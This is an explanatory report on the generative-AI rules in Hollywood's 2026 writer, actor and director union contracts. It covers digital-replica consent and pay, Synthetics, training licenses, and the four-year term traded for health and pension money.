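# AI protections in the 2026 WGA, SAG-AFTRA and DGA agreements

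## Who made these contracts, and what had they said about AI before 2026?

In 2026 three Hollywood unions ratified new four-year contracts with the major film and television studios and streaming services. The unions are the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists (SAG-AFTRA) and the Directors Guild of America (DGA). Each contract sets pay, benefit contributions and working conditions, and includes rules on generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, sound or video. Most of those rules build on terms the same parties first agreed in 2023, when writers and performers went on strike, partly over AI.

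### The unions and the studios' alliance

The WGA represents writers of films and scripted television, and some writers of comedy-variety, quiz, documentary and news programs. It consists of two affiliated unions, WGA West and WGA East, which bargain together and sign one contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement.

SAG-AFTRA is much larger and more varied, with 160,000 members, including actors, stunt performers, singers, puppeteers, DJs and broadcast journalists. It was formed in 2012 when two older unions merged. The contract discussed here covers only members' work on films for theaters and scripted drama for television and streaming.

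The DGA had about 19,000 members at the time of its 2023 deal, according to Screen Daily. Besides directors, they include assistant directors, stage managers and unit production managers (who run a shoot's budget and logistics). An AI rule about "directors' duties" therefore also covers people whose work is largely scheduling and coordination.

All three unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which makes no films itself but bargains for hundreds of production companies. It negotiates nearly sixty industry-wide labor agreements, including those with musicians, stage crews and drivers. The companies named in the directors' 2023 contract include Disney, Warner Bros., Universal, Paramount, Columbia, Netflix, Apple and Amazon. The AMPTP signs on behalf of the companies on an attached list, and those companies must then meet the obligations. The contracts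 call these companies "Producer", "Company" or "Employer", depending on the union.

### How a Hollywood union contract works

A union contract of this kind sets minimum terms for individual deals. The lowest pay a company may offer for a given job is called the minimum, or scale, and anyone with enough bargaining power can ask for more. The memorandum that the WGA (2026) signed in April sets a first-year minimum of $5,490 a week for a writer on a weekly comedy-variety program. AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) list a minimum of $1,391 a day from July 2026 for a singer who performs alone or in a duo.

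Residuals are further payments made when a company reuses a film or program. Under the contract that the WGA (2023) signed, the yearly residual for an expensive streaming drama is a base that depends on the program's length, multiplied by a percentage that falls as the program ages and by a factor for the size of the streaming service. For a one-hour episode on a service with more than 45 million subscribers in the United States and Canada, the base for a writer of both story and script was $30,398. The first-year percentage was 45% and the subscriber factor 150%, so the writer received about $20,519 for that year. In the fifth year the percentage was 20% and the payment about $9,119. Many people in film and television live on residuals between jobs. In 1960, according to LAist, writers and actors struck for residuals on films shown on television, which was then the new technology.

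A deal is not binding until the union's members approve it. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, such as the one the DGA (2026) announced on June 9, 2026. The union's board then reviews the agreement, and the members vote on it. Associated Press (2026) noted that tentative agreements generally pass at both stages. Writers approved their 2026 agreement by 4,282 votes to 456.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires a company and the union that represents its workers to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. Neither side has to agree to anything, but a company must bargain over a mandatory subject before imposing a change to it. It may refuse to discuss other subjects, so it mattered a good deal whether AI was a mandatory one. Reynolds reports in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*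 that SAG-AFTRA took the position in January 2023 that the right to simulate an actor's voice, likeness or performance was a mandatory subject. The Act also entitles a union to information it needs to enforce its contract, and the writers expressly kept this right in their 2023 AI article.

Strikes mostly happen when a contract runs out, because American unions usually promise not to strike during its term and take disputes about its meaning to a neutral arbitrator instead. Exceptions tend to be narrow. DGA's *Memorandum of Agreement for Directors Guild of America Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023), for example, lets the guild tell members to stop work on a daytime serial that a company moves from television to streaming, but only on that program and ordinarily only after sixty days of bargaining have failed. A four-year term in 2026, instead of the customary three, therefore delays the unions'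 next ordinary chance to strike over AI until 2030.

A dispute during the term starts as a grievance, a formal complaint that one side has broken the contract. If the two sides cannot settle it, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The writers' 2023 contract has special procedures for some disputes. For example, the parties may disagree about how many subscribers to count for residuals when a streaming service is bundled with something else, such as free shipping. Each side then gives the arbitrator its best offer, and the arbitrator must pick one.

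After a negotiation, the parties sign a memorandum of agreement, which lists changes to the previous contract and can be hard to read alone. The actors' rules in force after 2023, for instance, consisted of a 2014 master agreement and amendments from 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2023. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) provides that whatever it does not modify stays the same. So if a 2026 memorandum doesn't mention an AI rule from 2023, that rule usually still applies. The unions also publish plain-language summaries, but these aren't binding. The WGA tells its members that the memorandum's wording controls wherever the two differ.

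### Generative AI, replicas and Synthetics

In 2023, the writers and the studios agreed on a working definition of generative AI, while acknowledging that definitions vary. They defined it as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on those patterns, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. They excluded what they called traditional AI, such as the technologies already common in computer graphics and visual effects. A dragon that effects artists build with conventional software therefore falls outside the AI rules, even if the software is partly automated. The directors' definition is nearly the same.

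A digital replica is a digital copy of a real, identifiable performer's voice or likeness. For example, a studio might scan an actor during a shoot and later use the scan to show her inside a burning building she never entered. Under the actors' contracts, a replica is "employment-based" if the producer made it in connection with the performer's job on a production. It is "independently created" if it came from elsewhere, for instance if the performer already owned a replica of herself and licensed it.

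A Synthetic looks like a human performer but is nobody. Suppose a producer has software generate a hotel clerk, face and voice included, who resembles no actual person. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), which summarizes the deal for voting members, gives four conditions for what the parties then called a "synthetic performer":

- it gives the clear impression of being a real performer, but not one whom anybody could identify;
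- no human voices it;
- it is not a digital replica;
- the producer has not hired a human performer for the role.

The 2026 deal shortened the name to "Synthetic" and kept the substance, judging by the excerpt in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

A figure with an invented face is not a Synthetic if a human actor speaks its lines. The law firm Perkins Coie classes such a figure as a digital replica. That seems hasty, because the union's summary describes a replica as a copy that stands in for a performance the person did not give, and here the actor gave the vocal performance. Ordinary voice acting for an invented face looks more like plain employment under the contract.

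The distinction matters because a person whose replica is used can refuse or name a price. There is no such person for a Synthetic, and the actor who loses the part may never learn that the part existed, so only the union is in a position to bargain over Synthetics.

### How AI became a strike issue

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a few months before the writers' contract was due to expire on May 1, 2023. Henerson (2026), writing in the guild's magazine, recalls that studios were already looking for ways to get more work out of fewer writers, and that AI looked like another way to do it.

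Writers feared that a studio could generate a rough draft with AI and hire a writer only to fix it. Under their contract, a rewrite pays much less than an original script, so the studio would owe the smaller fee. The writer might also have to share credit with the draft, and credit affects residuals. Studios could do this even if ChatGPT wrote bad screenplays. Some writers feared worse. Michael Schur, who created *The Good Place* and sat on the guild's bargaining committee, thought the companies might decide before 2026 that they did not need writers at all.

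The writers went on strike on May 2, 2023. The directors, who were not on strike, reached a tentative deal first, on June 3. Axios' *Hollywood attempts to set AI rules with DGA deal* (2023) described it as the first labor agreement with specific language on AI. Directors had less to fear from AI, at least at the time, because few people could see how a machine would do a director's job. Reynolds attributes the deal's milder terms to this.

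SAG-AFTRA opened talks in the same week but reached no agreement, and its members struck on July 14. The two strikes together stopped much of the year's American film and television production. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the studios wanted to scan background actors (extras) and reuse the scans in other projects forever without consent or adequate pay. The AMPTP denied this and said its proposal included consent and compensation.

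By October the argument had narrowed to what counts as consent. The studios were now offering to get an actor's written consent before they made or used a replica, with separate consent and payment for any later use. Crabtree-Ireland objected that a studio could still ask for rights across a whole franchise on an actor's first day of work, when refusing might mean losing the job. The objection is strong because a signature is weak evidence of consent if the actor had no real chance to refuse. The parties mostly accepted it in the final deal, which generally requires consent for using a replica in another project to be given at the time of that use, except for projects the producer has already identified and described.

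The writers' strike ended in late September after 148 days, and members ratified the contract on October 9. The actors' strike ended on November 9 after 118 days, and their ratification vote closed on December 5.

AI was one of several issues in the 2023 strikes. The actors and studios also disagreed over streaming residuals and minimum pay, and Henerson calls AI only "a factor" in the writers' strike. When SAG-AFTRA's leaders recommended their deal to members, they named AI alongside pay in the opening summary. But in the list of highlights that followed, consent for digital replicas came twelfth, after the streaming bonus, wage increases, relocation allowances and several rules on auditions. The order is weak evidence of priorities, but it suggests that the union expected money to matter most to members when they voted.

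### The three settlements of 2023

The writers and the studios agreed that AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and other writing that earns pay and credit. A company that gives a writer an AI-generated draft must disclose that AI generated it and pay the writer as if the draft did not exist. This addresses the fear that companies would use AI drafts to get cheap rewrites.

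The central rule for performers is that, with some exceptions, a producer who wants to use a replica must pay for it and get the performer's consent to a reasonably specific description of the use. The rules for synthetics were much weaker. The producer only had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any".

The directors' contract requires companies to assign DGA members' customary duties to a person, and the companies acknowledged that generative AI is not a person. They also agreed to consult the director or other employee concerned before using generative AI for creative elements. According to Reynolds, critics inside the guild pointed out that consultation leaves the final decision with the studio.

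All three unions also won regular meetings with the companies about their use of AI, but none won payment for training AI on existing films and scripts. The writers reserved their legal right to object to such training, and the companies promised to discuss possible payment with the performers and directors.

The writers' contract ran until May 1, 2026, and the other two until June 30. A new memorandum would carry most of the AI rules forward unless the parties changed them. The directors' AI terms, however, were in a sideletter, a letter attached to the main contract, with its own expiry date of June 30, 2026. They would have lapsed without an extension. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reports that the two sides agreed to extend them.

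## How were the 2026 agreements reached, and how much of them concerns AI?

The three unions settled with the AMPTP one after another between April and June 2026, without striking. The companies wanted four-year contracts instead of three-year ones and got them largely by putting more money into health and pension plans. All three unions also bargained over AI, with results ranging from one short clause for the writers to a dozen changes for the actors.

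### From the first talks to the last vote

SAG-AFTRA bargained first in 2026, partly to have more time to negotiate over AI and a fund that pays actors whose streaming programs do well, according to TheWrap's *Directors Guild Begins Final Stage of 2026 Hollywood Labor Contract Cycle*. The directors had gone first in 2014, 2017 and 2020. SAG-AFTRA's talks began on February 9 and paused on March 15 so that the AMPTP could bargain with the writers.

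The WGA and the AMPTP reached a deal in only about three weeks. They had settled at the last minute in 2017 and missed the deadline in 2023, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*. SAG-AFTRA's negotiators resumed talks on April 27 and reached a deal on May 2, the day it was announced, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The DGA negotiated last.

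| Union | Talks began | Tentative deal | Ratified | Vote in favor | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Mid-March | April 4 | April 24 | 90.38% (4,282 to 456) | May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030 |
| SAG-AFTRA | February 9 | May 2 | June 4 | 91.42%, on 19.25% turnout | July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030 |
| DGA | May 11 | June 9 | June 25 | "Overwhelmingly"; no count announced | July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030 |

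TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* gives the actors' result. Turnout was so low that only about 18% of eligible members voted for the contract, and fewer than 2% voted against it. Those who didn't vote may have been content with the contract or resigned to it. The Associated Press (2026) described the talks as free of drama and a walkout as never likely, and the lack of tension probably kept some members from voting. The DGA (2026) gave no figures when it announced its result.

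### Health and pension money for a fourth year

The companies proposed the four-year term. It is the first item in the writers' memorandum, labeled "Producers' Proposal No. 1". According to *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), in SAG-AFTRA's magazine, the studios and streamers proposed the extra year to make the industry more stable, and the union agreed only after they offered members enough in return. Hollywood unions had signed contracts of similar length in the 1960s.

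The writers' most urgent need was money for their health fund. Companies pay a percentage of each writer's earnings into the fund, and those contributions no longer covered its costs. According to the WGA's summary of the deal, the cost of in-network care had risen 13% a year since 2019. Meanwhile, there were fewer jobs, and more writers were relying on coverage they had earned in better years. A writer qualified for coverage by earning $46,759 in a year. At the old contribution rate of 13%, those earnings brought the fund about $6,100, while average care cost it nearly $25,000. A writer had to earn nearly $190,000 before the contributions covered that cost.

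The companies agreed to raise the rate to 16.25% in May 2026 and 16.75% a year later. They also agreed to pay it on more of what well-paid writers earn. Suppose a studio pays a screenwriter $400,000 for a film. Under the old contract it owed the fund 13% of the first $250,000, or $32,500. Under a contract signed after May 2028 it will owe 16.75% of the full amount, or $67,000.

The guild projects that these changes will bring the health fund at least $321 million more over the four years. Of that, $280 million is new money from the companies. The rest comes from a parental-leave fund that had been taking in much more than it paid out. When the guild last sought extra health money, in 2017, it expected to gain $66 million over three years.

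Writers will also pay more for health coverage. From January 2027, a single writer on the main plan will pay a premium of $75 a month, up from nothing, and a family of three or more will pay $200, up from $50. The yearly limit on a member's share of in-network bills rises from $1,000 to $2,500. A cheaper plan with a smaller network of doctors will be available from $25 a month.

Writers could previously earn a credit toward future coverage in any year they qualified for the plan, and use these credits when work was scarce. From 2027 the first credit will require earnings of $200,000, so a middle-income writer who makes $100,000 a year will go from one credit a year to none. Each quarter of extended coverage on the main plan will require four credits instead of two and a half. The writers also accepted a raise of 1.5% in most minimums in the first year and 3% in each of the other three, while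 the actors got 3% every year.

The directors' health plan was in less danger, although it lost $38 million in 2024. TheWrap reports that company contributions will rise from 11.25% of pay to 13.5% in the first year and 14% in the second, a 24.4% increase in the rate. The guild can put the last half point into certain salaries and residuals instead if it gives notice by December 15, 2026, according to AMPTP's *2026-30 DGA Basic Agreement Wage Tables* (2026). Directors will also pay more for their coverage, but the negotiators left the amounts to the plan's trustees.

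For the actors, the main gain of this kind was a single pension plan. The two unions that formed SAG-AFTRA had never combined their plans, so work in film and television could count toward two separate ones. According to the Association of Talent Agents, nearly a thousand members a year earned enough in total to qualify toward a pension but too little in either plan. The companies agreed to help combine the plans by a target date of January 1, 2028, and to contribute an additional 1%. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the companies also raised their health contributions by 1%.

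TheWrap's account of the bargain relies partly on unnamed insiders, and no clause in the writers' memorandum ties the health money to the fourth year. But SAG-AFTRA's explanation to its members supports the account, as does the fact that the companies proposed the longer term. The AMPTP also seems unlikely to have offered record sums without getting something in return.

The writers kept all their AI rules from 2023, including their right to seek information for enforcing them. There is therefore less support for another suspected trade, suggested by RedShark News' *No more strikes?*, in which the writers gave up AI enforcement in return for the $321 million. They did fail to get payment when studios license scripts to train AI. The companies refused to share that revenue with any of the unions, including the directors, whose health plan was in better shape. That suggests the companies would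 have refused the writers even if the guild had not needed the money.

### Is AI the center of the agreements?

In July 2026 the law firm Jackson Lewis, in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, told employers that the three agreements "focus on how AI use will be governed". The firm identified common themes, such as more detailed rules for digital replicas, broader duties of notice and consent, and more attention to AI training. Its article is a reasonable guide to the AI clauses, and lawyers advising employers about AI have good reason to concentrate on them. But because the article doesn't mention the health plans, the pension merger or the four-year term, it makes AI look like the main subject of the negotiations.

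The writers' agreement fits the firm's description worst. The memorandum has 46 pages and 30 numbered items. AI is item 15 and fills less than a page. Health and pensions fill nearly six pages, and a two-page attachment lists the changes in members' health benefits. Most of the other items concern pay and working conditions:

- a new minimum of $57,500 for rewriting nearly all of an expensive film's script;
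- a rise from $14,118 to $20,000 in the minimum for a format, which sets out the framework of a proposed series;
- a larger bonus, 75% of the streaming residual instead of 50%, for programs that draw a big enough audience.

Page counts are a crude measure because the parties reprinted long passages of the old contract to change a few words, and they did not need to reprint AI rules that stayed the same. AI therefore matters more in the writers' full contract than in the list of changes. Still, the guild's leaders also emphasized the health fund over AI. They called the fund "a key focus" of the negotiations and gave AI one short paragraph in their summary. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI, even though the magazine considered AI the biggest sticking point.

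KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) quotes part of the guild's first announcement. In that part, the negotiators stressed the health plan and mentioned unpaid work, but not AI. Three weeks later, the WGA (2026) marked the ratification with a list of gains that did not include AI. Tom Fontana, the president of WGA East, mentioned AI only as a trend for the guilds to monitor.

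Jackson Lewis also makes the writers' AI terms look newer than they are. It lists regular meetings about AI, and discussion of how companies use it, among the provisions that the 2026 agreement "preserves and strengthens", but the writers had won both in 2023. The new term requires companies to notify the guild when they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and to discuss the license if the guild asks. It does not require them to pay anything.

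AI was one of the directors' three priorities. Christopher Nolan, the DGA's president, listed them as securing the health plan, protecting jobs, and keeping members secure as AI changes the industry. Two of the five highlights that the DGA (2026) announced concern AI. One renews the 2023 safeguards, and the other covers new rights for directors over AI-generated footage and an employer-funded training program. According to TheWrap, studios must also disclose their plans for using AI on a project when they negotiate a director's employment.

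On jobs, the directors bargained mostly over issues other than AI. The companies promised to send senior executives to Washington to lobby for a federal tax incentive for film and television. They also accepted limits on when someone who already has another job on a series, such as its lead actor, can direct episodes. These terms respond to a shortage of work that the guild does not attribute to AI alone.

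The actors' deal comes much closer to what Jackson Lewis describes. The Association of Talent Agents lists twelve changes under AI, which make up about a quarter of its excerpt from the union's summary, more than any other subject. Several go well beyond notice and discussion. For example, producers will need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a digital replica, for productions that start filming in July 2027 or later. The agents left out much of the material on residuals and health contributions, so AI's share of the full 18-page summary is probably smaller. The studios rejected a fee on AI performers that the union wanted.

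SAG-AFTRA's leaders treated the AI protections as one of their main achievements. The magazine's headline put AI protections before pay and pensions. Sean Astin, the union's president, named AI, streaming economics and pension stability among half a dozen problems the agreement was meant to address. When members ratified the deal, chief negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland mentioned the pension merger first, then the rules on Synthetics, then residuals.

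The companies described the round differently. In its closing statement, the AMPTP praised the directors' contract for its health contributions, wages, residuals and job protections, and spoke of stability for the whole industry, but did not mention AI. This omission is only weak evidence about what mattered in the negotiations, because employers have an interest in advertising the money they paid and saying little about limits on their own choices.

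AI was a major issue, as Jackson Lewis says, but it was not the center of the agreements. All three unions bargained over it and got something new, and for the actors it was one of the two or three most important subjects. The writers' deal was mainly about money, especially for health care, and the directors put their health plan first. In all three negotiations, the union accepted a longer term in exchange for better pay and benefits.

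AI did affect that exchange in one way that the AI clauses don't show. TheWrap reported after the writers' deal that unions would want large concessions before accepting longer contracts, because AI was developing quickly and the industry was shrinking. Nobody has said how much of the $280 million was compensation for the risk of AI developing further during a fourth year.

### The objection to four years

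Some SAG-AFTRA members objected to the fourth year, arguing that AI was changing too fast for such a long contract, RedShark News reports. They also found the test for using a Synthetic, "significant additional value", too vague and expected studios to push its limits. If that happens, the union can bargain and take a dispute to an arbitrator, but it cannot strike over AI until 2030.

They have some reason to worry, given what happened under the last contract. In 2023, the parties agreed on weak rules for synthetic performers. Two years later, an AI-generated "actress" named Tilly Norwood caused a major controversy in Hollywood over such performers, and SAG-AFTRA had to wait for the 2026 negotiations to seek stricter terms.

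The same could happen with payment for AI training. The AMPTP argued in 2026 that studios had not yet found a way to make significant money by licensing their work to AI companies, and that it did not want to bargain over hypothetical deals. In one recent example, Disney's planned partnership with OpenAI on generative video ended after OpenAI shut down its video software, Sora. But if such licenses become profitable in 2027, the unions will ordinarily have to wait about three years before they can strike for a share.

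The delay could also weaken the unions. A strike works because studios need the people who have stopped working. If AI can do more of that work by 2030, a strike then may cost the studios less than an earlier one would have.

But the fourth year adds only one year to the unions' wait, since ordinary three-year contracts would still have kept them from striking over AI until 2029. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast for a four-year contract should probably worry about a three-year one too. A clause letting the union reopen bargaining on AI partway through, and strike if talks failed, would address that concern more directly than a shorter contract. The writers' memorandum adds no such clause. It keeps the meetings about AI, which companies must hold at least twice a year if the guild asks, but the guild cannot use them to force a change in the contract.

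The unions had practical reasons to accept the longer term anyway. The writers' fund needed money soon, and a strike would have reduced contributions, which depend on what writers earn. The AMPTP also wanted the fourth year enough to make concessions on matters it had previously refused to discuss, such as covering choreographers under the actors' contract. TheWrap credits the AMPTP's new president, Greg Hessinger, with a more diplomatic approach than in earlier rounds. A union that refused the longer term might have lost some of these gains without getting stronger AI rules.

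Members' votes don't show whether this was a good trade, because they had to accept or reject each agreement as a whole. More than 90% of the writers and actors who voted said yes, but someone who disliked the fourth year could still have voted yes to get the health money or the pension merger. The extra year also brought most writers and actors another 3% raise in their minimums.

### When the contracts expire

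The writers' contract ends on May 1, 2030, and the actors' and directors' contracts end on June 30 of that year. A similar gap in 2023 left the writers on strike alone for about ten weeks before the actors joined them. If the unions wanted to start a strike over AI together in 2030, the writers would have to keep working after their contract expired until the other contracts ended.

Under the writers' contract, either side can give notice that it wants a new agreement from the end of January 2030, ninety days before the old one expires. Talks must begin within thirty days of the notice. Ray (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* that the television animation contracts SAG-AFTRA members ratified in October 2026 also have four-year terms.

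## When may a studio make and use a digital copy of an actor?

A studio usually needs an actor's written consent to scan her for a digital replica. It needs her consent again before using the replica to show her doing something she did not do, and it must usually pay her for that use. SAG-AFTRA won these rules in 2023. The 2026 agreement keeps them and makes ten changes, mostly to cover cases that the 2023 wording missed or left unclear.

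The studio owns any replica it makes in the course of an actor's job. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, explains that the consent rules limit how the studio may use it. Older rules work the same way for film clips, which a studio owns but cannot reuse without the actor's consent and a payment.

### Two kinds of replica

Under the 2023 SAG-AFTRA memorandum, a replica made in connection with a performer's job counted as employment-based only if she physically participated in making it and its purpose was to portray her in images or sound that she did not perform. Such a replica remains employment-based even if the studio later uses it in another film.

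A digital copy counts as an independently created replica only if it gives the clear impression of an identifiable performer playing a character and the production has not hired that performer for the role.

### Notice and consent

A producer that wants to scan an actor must tell her at least 48 hours ahead, or when it hires her if that is less than 48 hours before the scan. It must also get her "clear and conspicuous" consent. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), the actor must sign or initial the consent separately, so a paragraph in bold type is not enough by itself.

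An actor's consent to a scan does not cover use of the replica. Before using the replica to create a new performance in the same film, the producer generally needs the actor's consent to a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. The producer can get this consent in the employment contract, before filming starts.

The contract doesn't define "reasonably specific". The union told members it was confident that an arbitrator would require a specific description. That may be optimistic, since "reasonably" presumably allows some generality, and a producer may not know every shot in advance. A description such as "falling from the bridge in the final chase" would probably be enough, while "as needed for the picture" probably would not. The union asks members to contact it if a description seems inadequate.

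To use the replica in a different film, the studio must also bargain separately with the actor, and it normally cannot get her consent when it first hires her. She can consent early to projects that the studio has already identified and described, such as a trilogy, but that consent is valid only if the studio also employs her in the later film or she dies before its production begins. For a television series, the union says the studio must identify each episode and describe how it will use the replica in it.

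Consent given during an actor's lifetime remains valid after her death unless she limited it. If she gave none, the producer must ask whoever represents her rights, usually her estate, for consent. If the producer cannot identify or find a representative, it must ask the union. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains to members who asked why the union should have this power that the law gives a dead performer's likeness little protection in films, so without the clause a producer might not have to ask anyone.

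Some actors signed contracts before 2023 that let a studio use their "simulated likeness and voice". SAG-AFTRA considers such clauses void where they conflict with the union contract, but it acknowledged it had no arbitration decision on this. It holds that the 2023 consent rules apply to any new use of earlier scans.

### How the producer works out the pay

Time spent on a scan counts as work time if the actor is also working for the producer that day. If she comes in only for the scan, she generally gets a full day's pay, or half a day's pay if the producer chose the day to suit her schedule and the session lasts no more than four hours.

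When a replica performs scenes that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer estimates how many days she would have worked and pays her for each one at her daily rate or the minimum, whichever is higher. AMPTP's wage tables list a minimum of $1,283 a day for the year from July 2026. If a producer hires an actor for one day at that rate, then uses her replica for scenes that would have taken four more days, it owes her another $5,132, or $6,415 in all. The weekly minimum is $4,456, so at these rates the producer would save on wages by hiring her in person for the week.

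A replica can still save money in other ways, because the producer's estimate leaves out overtime, meal periods, rest periods and paid days between shooting days. The producer must make the estimate in good faith and use objective criteria, but an actor may find it hard to challenge a figure for work that never took place.

The producer owes nothing extra if the actor's existing pay would have covered the work. For example, the minimum for a major guest role in a one-hour drama is based on eight days' pay. If the actor works three days and the producer uses her replica for work that would have taken her three more, she gets no more money. She also gets no more when the producer uses the replica in a scene she performed herself, for instance to move her from the front seat of a car to the back.

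Performers under Schedule F, who are well-paid film actors on a flat fee for a whole picture, have no contractual right to extra pay when a studio uses their digital replica, even in another film. But they can refuse consent for use in another film, so they can set a price for agreeing to it.

Other performers get at least the day rate when their replica from one film appears in another. They also earn residuals for the replica's use if they would have earned them by performing in person.

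### Background actors

Background actors have similar rights to notice and consent, but usually get no pay for the use of a replica in the film they were hired for. For a separate day of scanning, they get one day's minimum, which rose from $224 to $231 in July 2026. The contract sets no fee if the producer then adds the replica to the crowd in another scene of the same film.

Under the union agreement, a studio cannot use an extra's digital replica to avoid hiring her. If it would have hired her for a week, it cannot scan her on Monday and use the replica for the remaining days. A studio also cannot count replicas toward the number of extras it must hire on union terms for a scene. This protects jobs only up to that number, so a studio filming a stadium crowd may still fill most of the seats digitally. The rules also do not cover "tiling", in which a studio repeats footage of a small group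 to make a crowd look larger.

Background actors are better protected when a studio wants to use their replicas in a different film. The studio must get their consent after the original hiring, with no exception for a trilogy, and pay them at least the daily background minimum. If it uses a background actor's replica in a principal role, it must pay the actor the day-performer minimum for each day the role would have taken. It must also pay a background actor as a day performer if it alters her lips or face so that she appears to speak a line.

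### Changes that need no consent

A studio does not need consent if a performance remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". This applies both to new material made with an employment-based replica and to digital changes in existing footage. The 2023 contract also lists many purposes for which a producer may alter a performance freely:

- cosmetics, wardrobe, noise reduction, clarity and continuity;
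- timing, pitch and tone;
- cuts or changes to meet stricter broadcasting standards or get a rating for a wider audience;
- changes needed to sell a film in a particular market, such as removing talk of a plane crash for in-flight viewing;
- "an adjustment in dialogue or narration".

Most of these are ordinary editing, but an adjustment in dialogue could range from a corrected date to a line that changes a character's motives. The union told members that the exceptions to consent were "very limited", which seems too reassuring given the length of the list and how much the dialogue exception could cover.

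Under another exception, in a footnote, the rules on consent and pay for using a replica do not apply when the studio depicts something a human could not do without serious risk to life or health, or when the performer is unrecognizable, for example behind a mask. A studio that puts an actor's replica in a burning building may therefore owe her nothing extra for the shot, although it still needed her consent to scan her. The parties presumably wanted to protect established effects work, but the exception could matter a good deal in action films because many stunts are dangerous.

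### Replicas made without a scan

Software can now build a replica from the footage a studio shoots for the film. Under the 2023 wording, a producer could argue that such a replica was not employment-based because the actor had not physically participated in making it. It would not count as independently created either, because the producer had employed her in the role. The rule on altering existing footage would still have applied, but the rules on replicas might not have.

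The union had already rejected this reading. In a 2024 bulletin, it told members that they "might be asked to participate" in making an employment-based replica. Another bulletin, SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), treated a replica as employment-based if the producer had hired the actor for the performance used to make it. The union's argument was reasonable, since acting is physical, but an arbitrator might not have accepted it.

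According to the Association of Talent Agents, the new contract makes clear that a replica made without a scan is employment-based, so the usual consent and pay rules apply. The wording of the 2026 changes described here comes from the association's excerpt of the union's summary. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026) directs producers to the signed memorandum for the full terms, which may include conditions that the summary leaves out.

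An actor may still not know that such a replica exists. The 48-hour notice is counted back from when the studio needs her for a scan, and the studio does not need her to make this kind of replica. She might learn of it only when the studio asks for consent to use it.

### Scripts rewritten after the shoot

The 2023 exception for scenes that stay close to what was "scripted" did not specify which version of the script counted. After filming an actor's farewell scene, for example, a studio could have rewritten the script so that her character confesses to a murder, altered her performance to match, and argued that the scene was still as scripted.

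A script now counts only if the actor received it on or before the last day she performed the scene. In this example, the studio would have to ask for her consent unless it could treat the confession as a mere "adjustment in dialogue". If the studio calls her back to reshoot the scene, it can give her the new pages then, and she will at least know what they contain before she performs.

An actor may still object to a change that restores the script. Suppose she softens a cruel line on set and the studio uses her replica to put the original back. A producer could argue that matching the script is enough, because the exception refers to what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The summary does not address this case.

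### An actor's own replica, before and after July 2026

The 2023 contract set no minimum fee for an independently created replica, though the producer needed the actor's consent and had to make pension and health contributions on whatever it paid her. This gave producers a financial reason to license an actor's own replica instead of reusing one from an earlier film, for which they had to pay at least the day rate.

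In 2026 the day-performer rate became the minimum pay for an independently created replica. The actor must also receive residuals if a human would earn them for the same performance.

Suppose an actor has made a digital replica of herself, and a producer wants it for one scene that would take a day to film, in a film she is not otherwise in. Under the old contract, they could agree on $500. For a film that starts shooting in October 2026, the producer must pay at least $1,283. The contribution rate has also risen by one percentage point, to 22% for principal performers from September 6, according to SAGindie.

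| Cost of the scene | Actor's replica, spring 2026 | Actor in person, spring 2026 | Actor's replica, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $500, freely agreed | $1,246 minimum | $1,283 minimum |
| Pension and health contributions | $105 | $262 | $282 |
| Total before residuals | $605 | $1,508 | $1,565 |
| Residuals required? | No | Yes, if the performance qualifies | Yes, if the performance qualifies |

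In this example, the replica previously cost the producer about $900 less than hiring the actor in person for the minimum payment. That minimum is now the same for both, although a replica still saves the producer the cost of travel, meals and a day on set. The change matters most to actors with little bargaining power, because a star could already demand far more than the minimum.

The minimum payment is less clear if the replica does several days' work, because the summary sets the day rate as the minimum for "use" of the replica but includes no method for counting days. If an actor's own replica carries a role that would take five days to film, the minimum might be $1,283 for one day or $6,415 for five. When an employment-based replica does extra work in the same film, the producer must estimate the days. The union would have good reason to ask for the same method here, but the summary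 includes no such requirement.

The 2023 rules on these replicas also require no consent for a use that the First Amendment protects, such as parody, criticism or a docudrama. The summary does not list this exception among the changes. SAG-AFTRA tells members that their duty to work only under a union contract applies to any use of their replicas, so they may not license one to a non-union film.

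### Dubbing into another language

In 2023 the parties expressly allowed producers to alter an actor's voice, lips and face for foreign-language versions without her consent. The union said its contracts already permitted dubbing and the exception followed existing practice. But audiences hear someone else's voice in ordinary dubbing. A studio can use a replica to make an actor appear to speak fluent Korean in her own voice, and she may dislike the translation or the performance.

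The 2026 requirement to get her consent for such dubbing applies only to films and programs that start principal photography on or after July 1, 2027. It will not cover a film that starts shooting in June 2027, even if the studio releases it in 2028. It also will not cover films that studios have already made, which could be a large market for automated dubbing.

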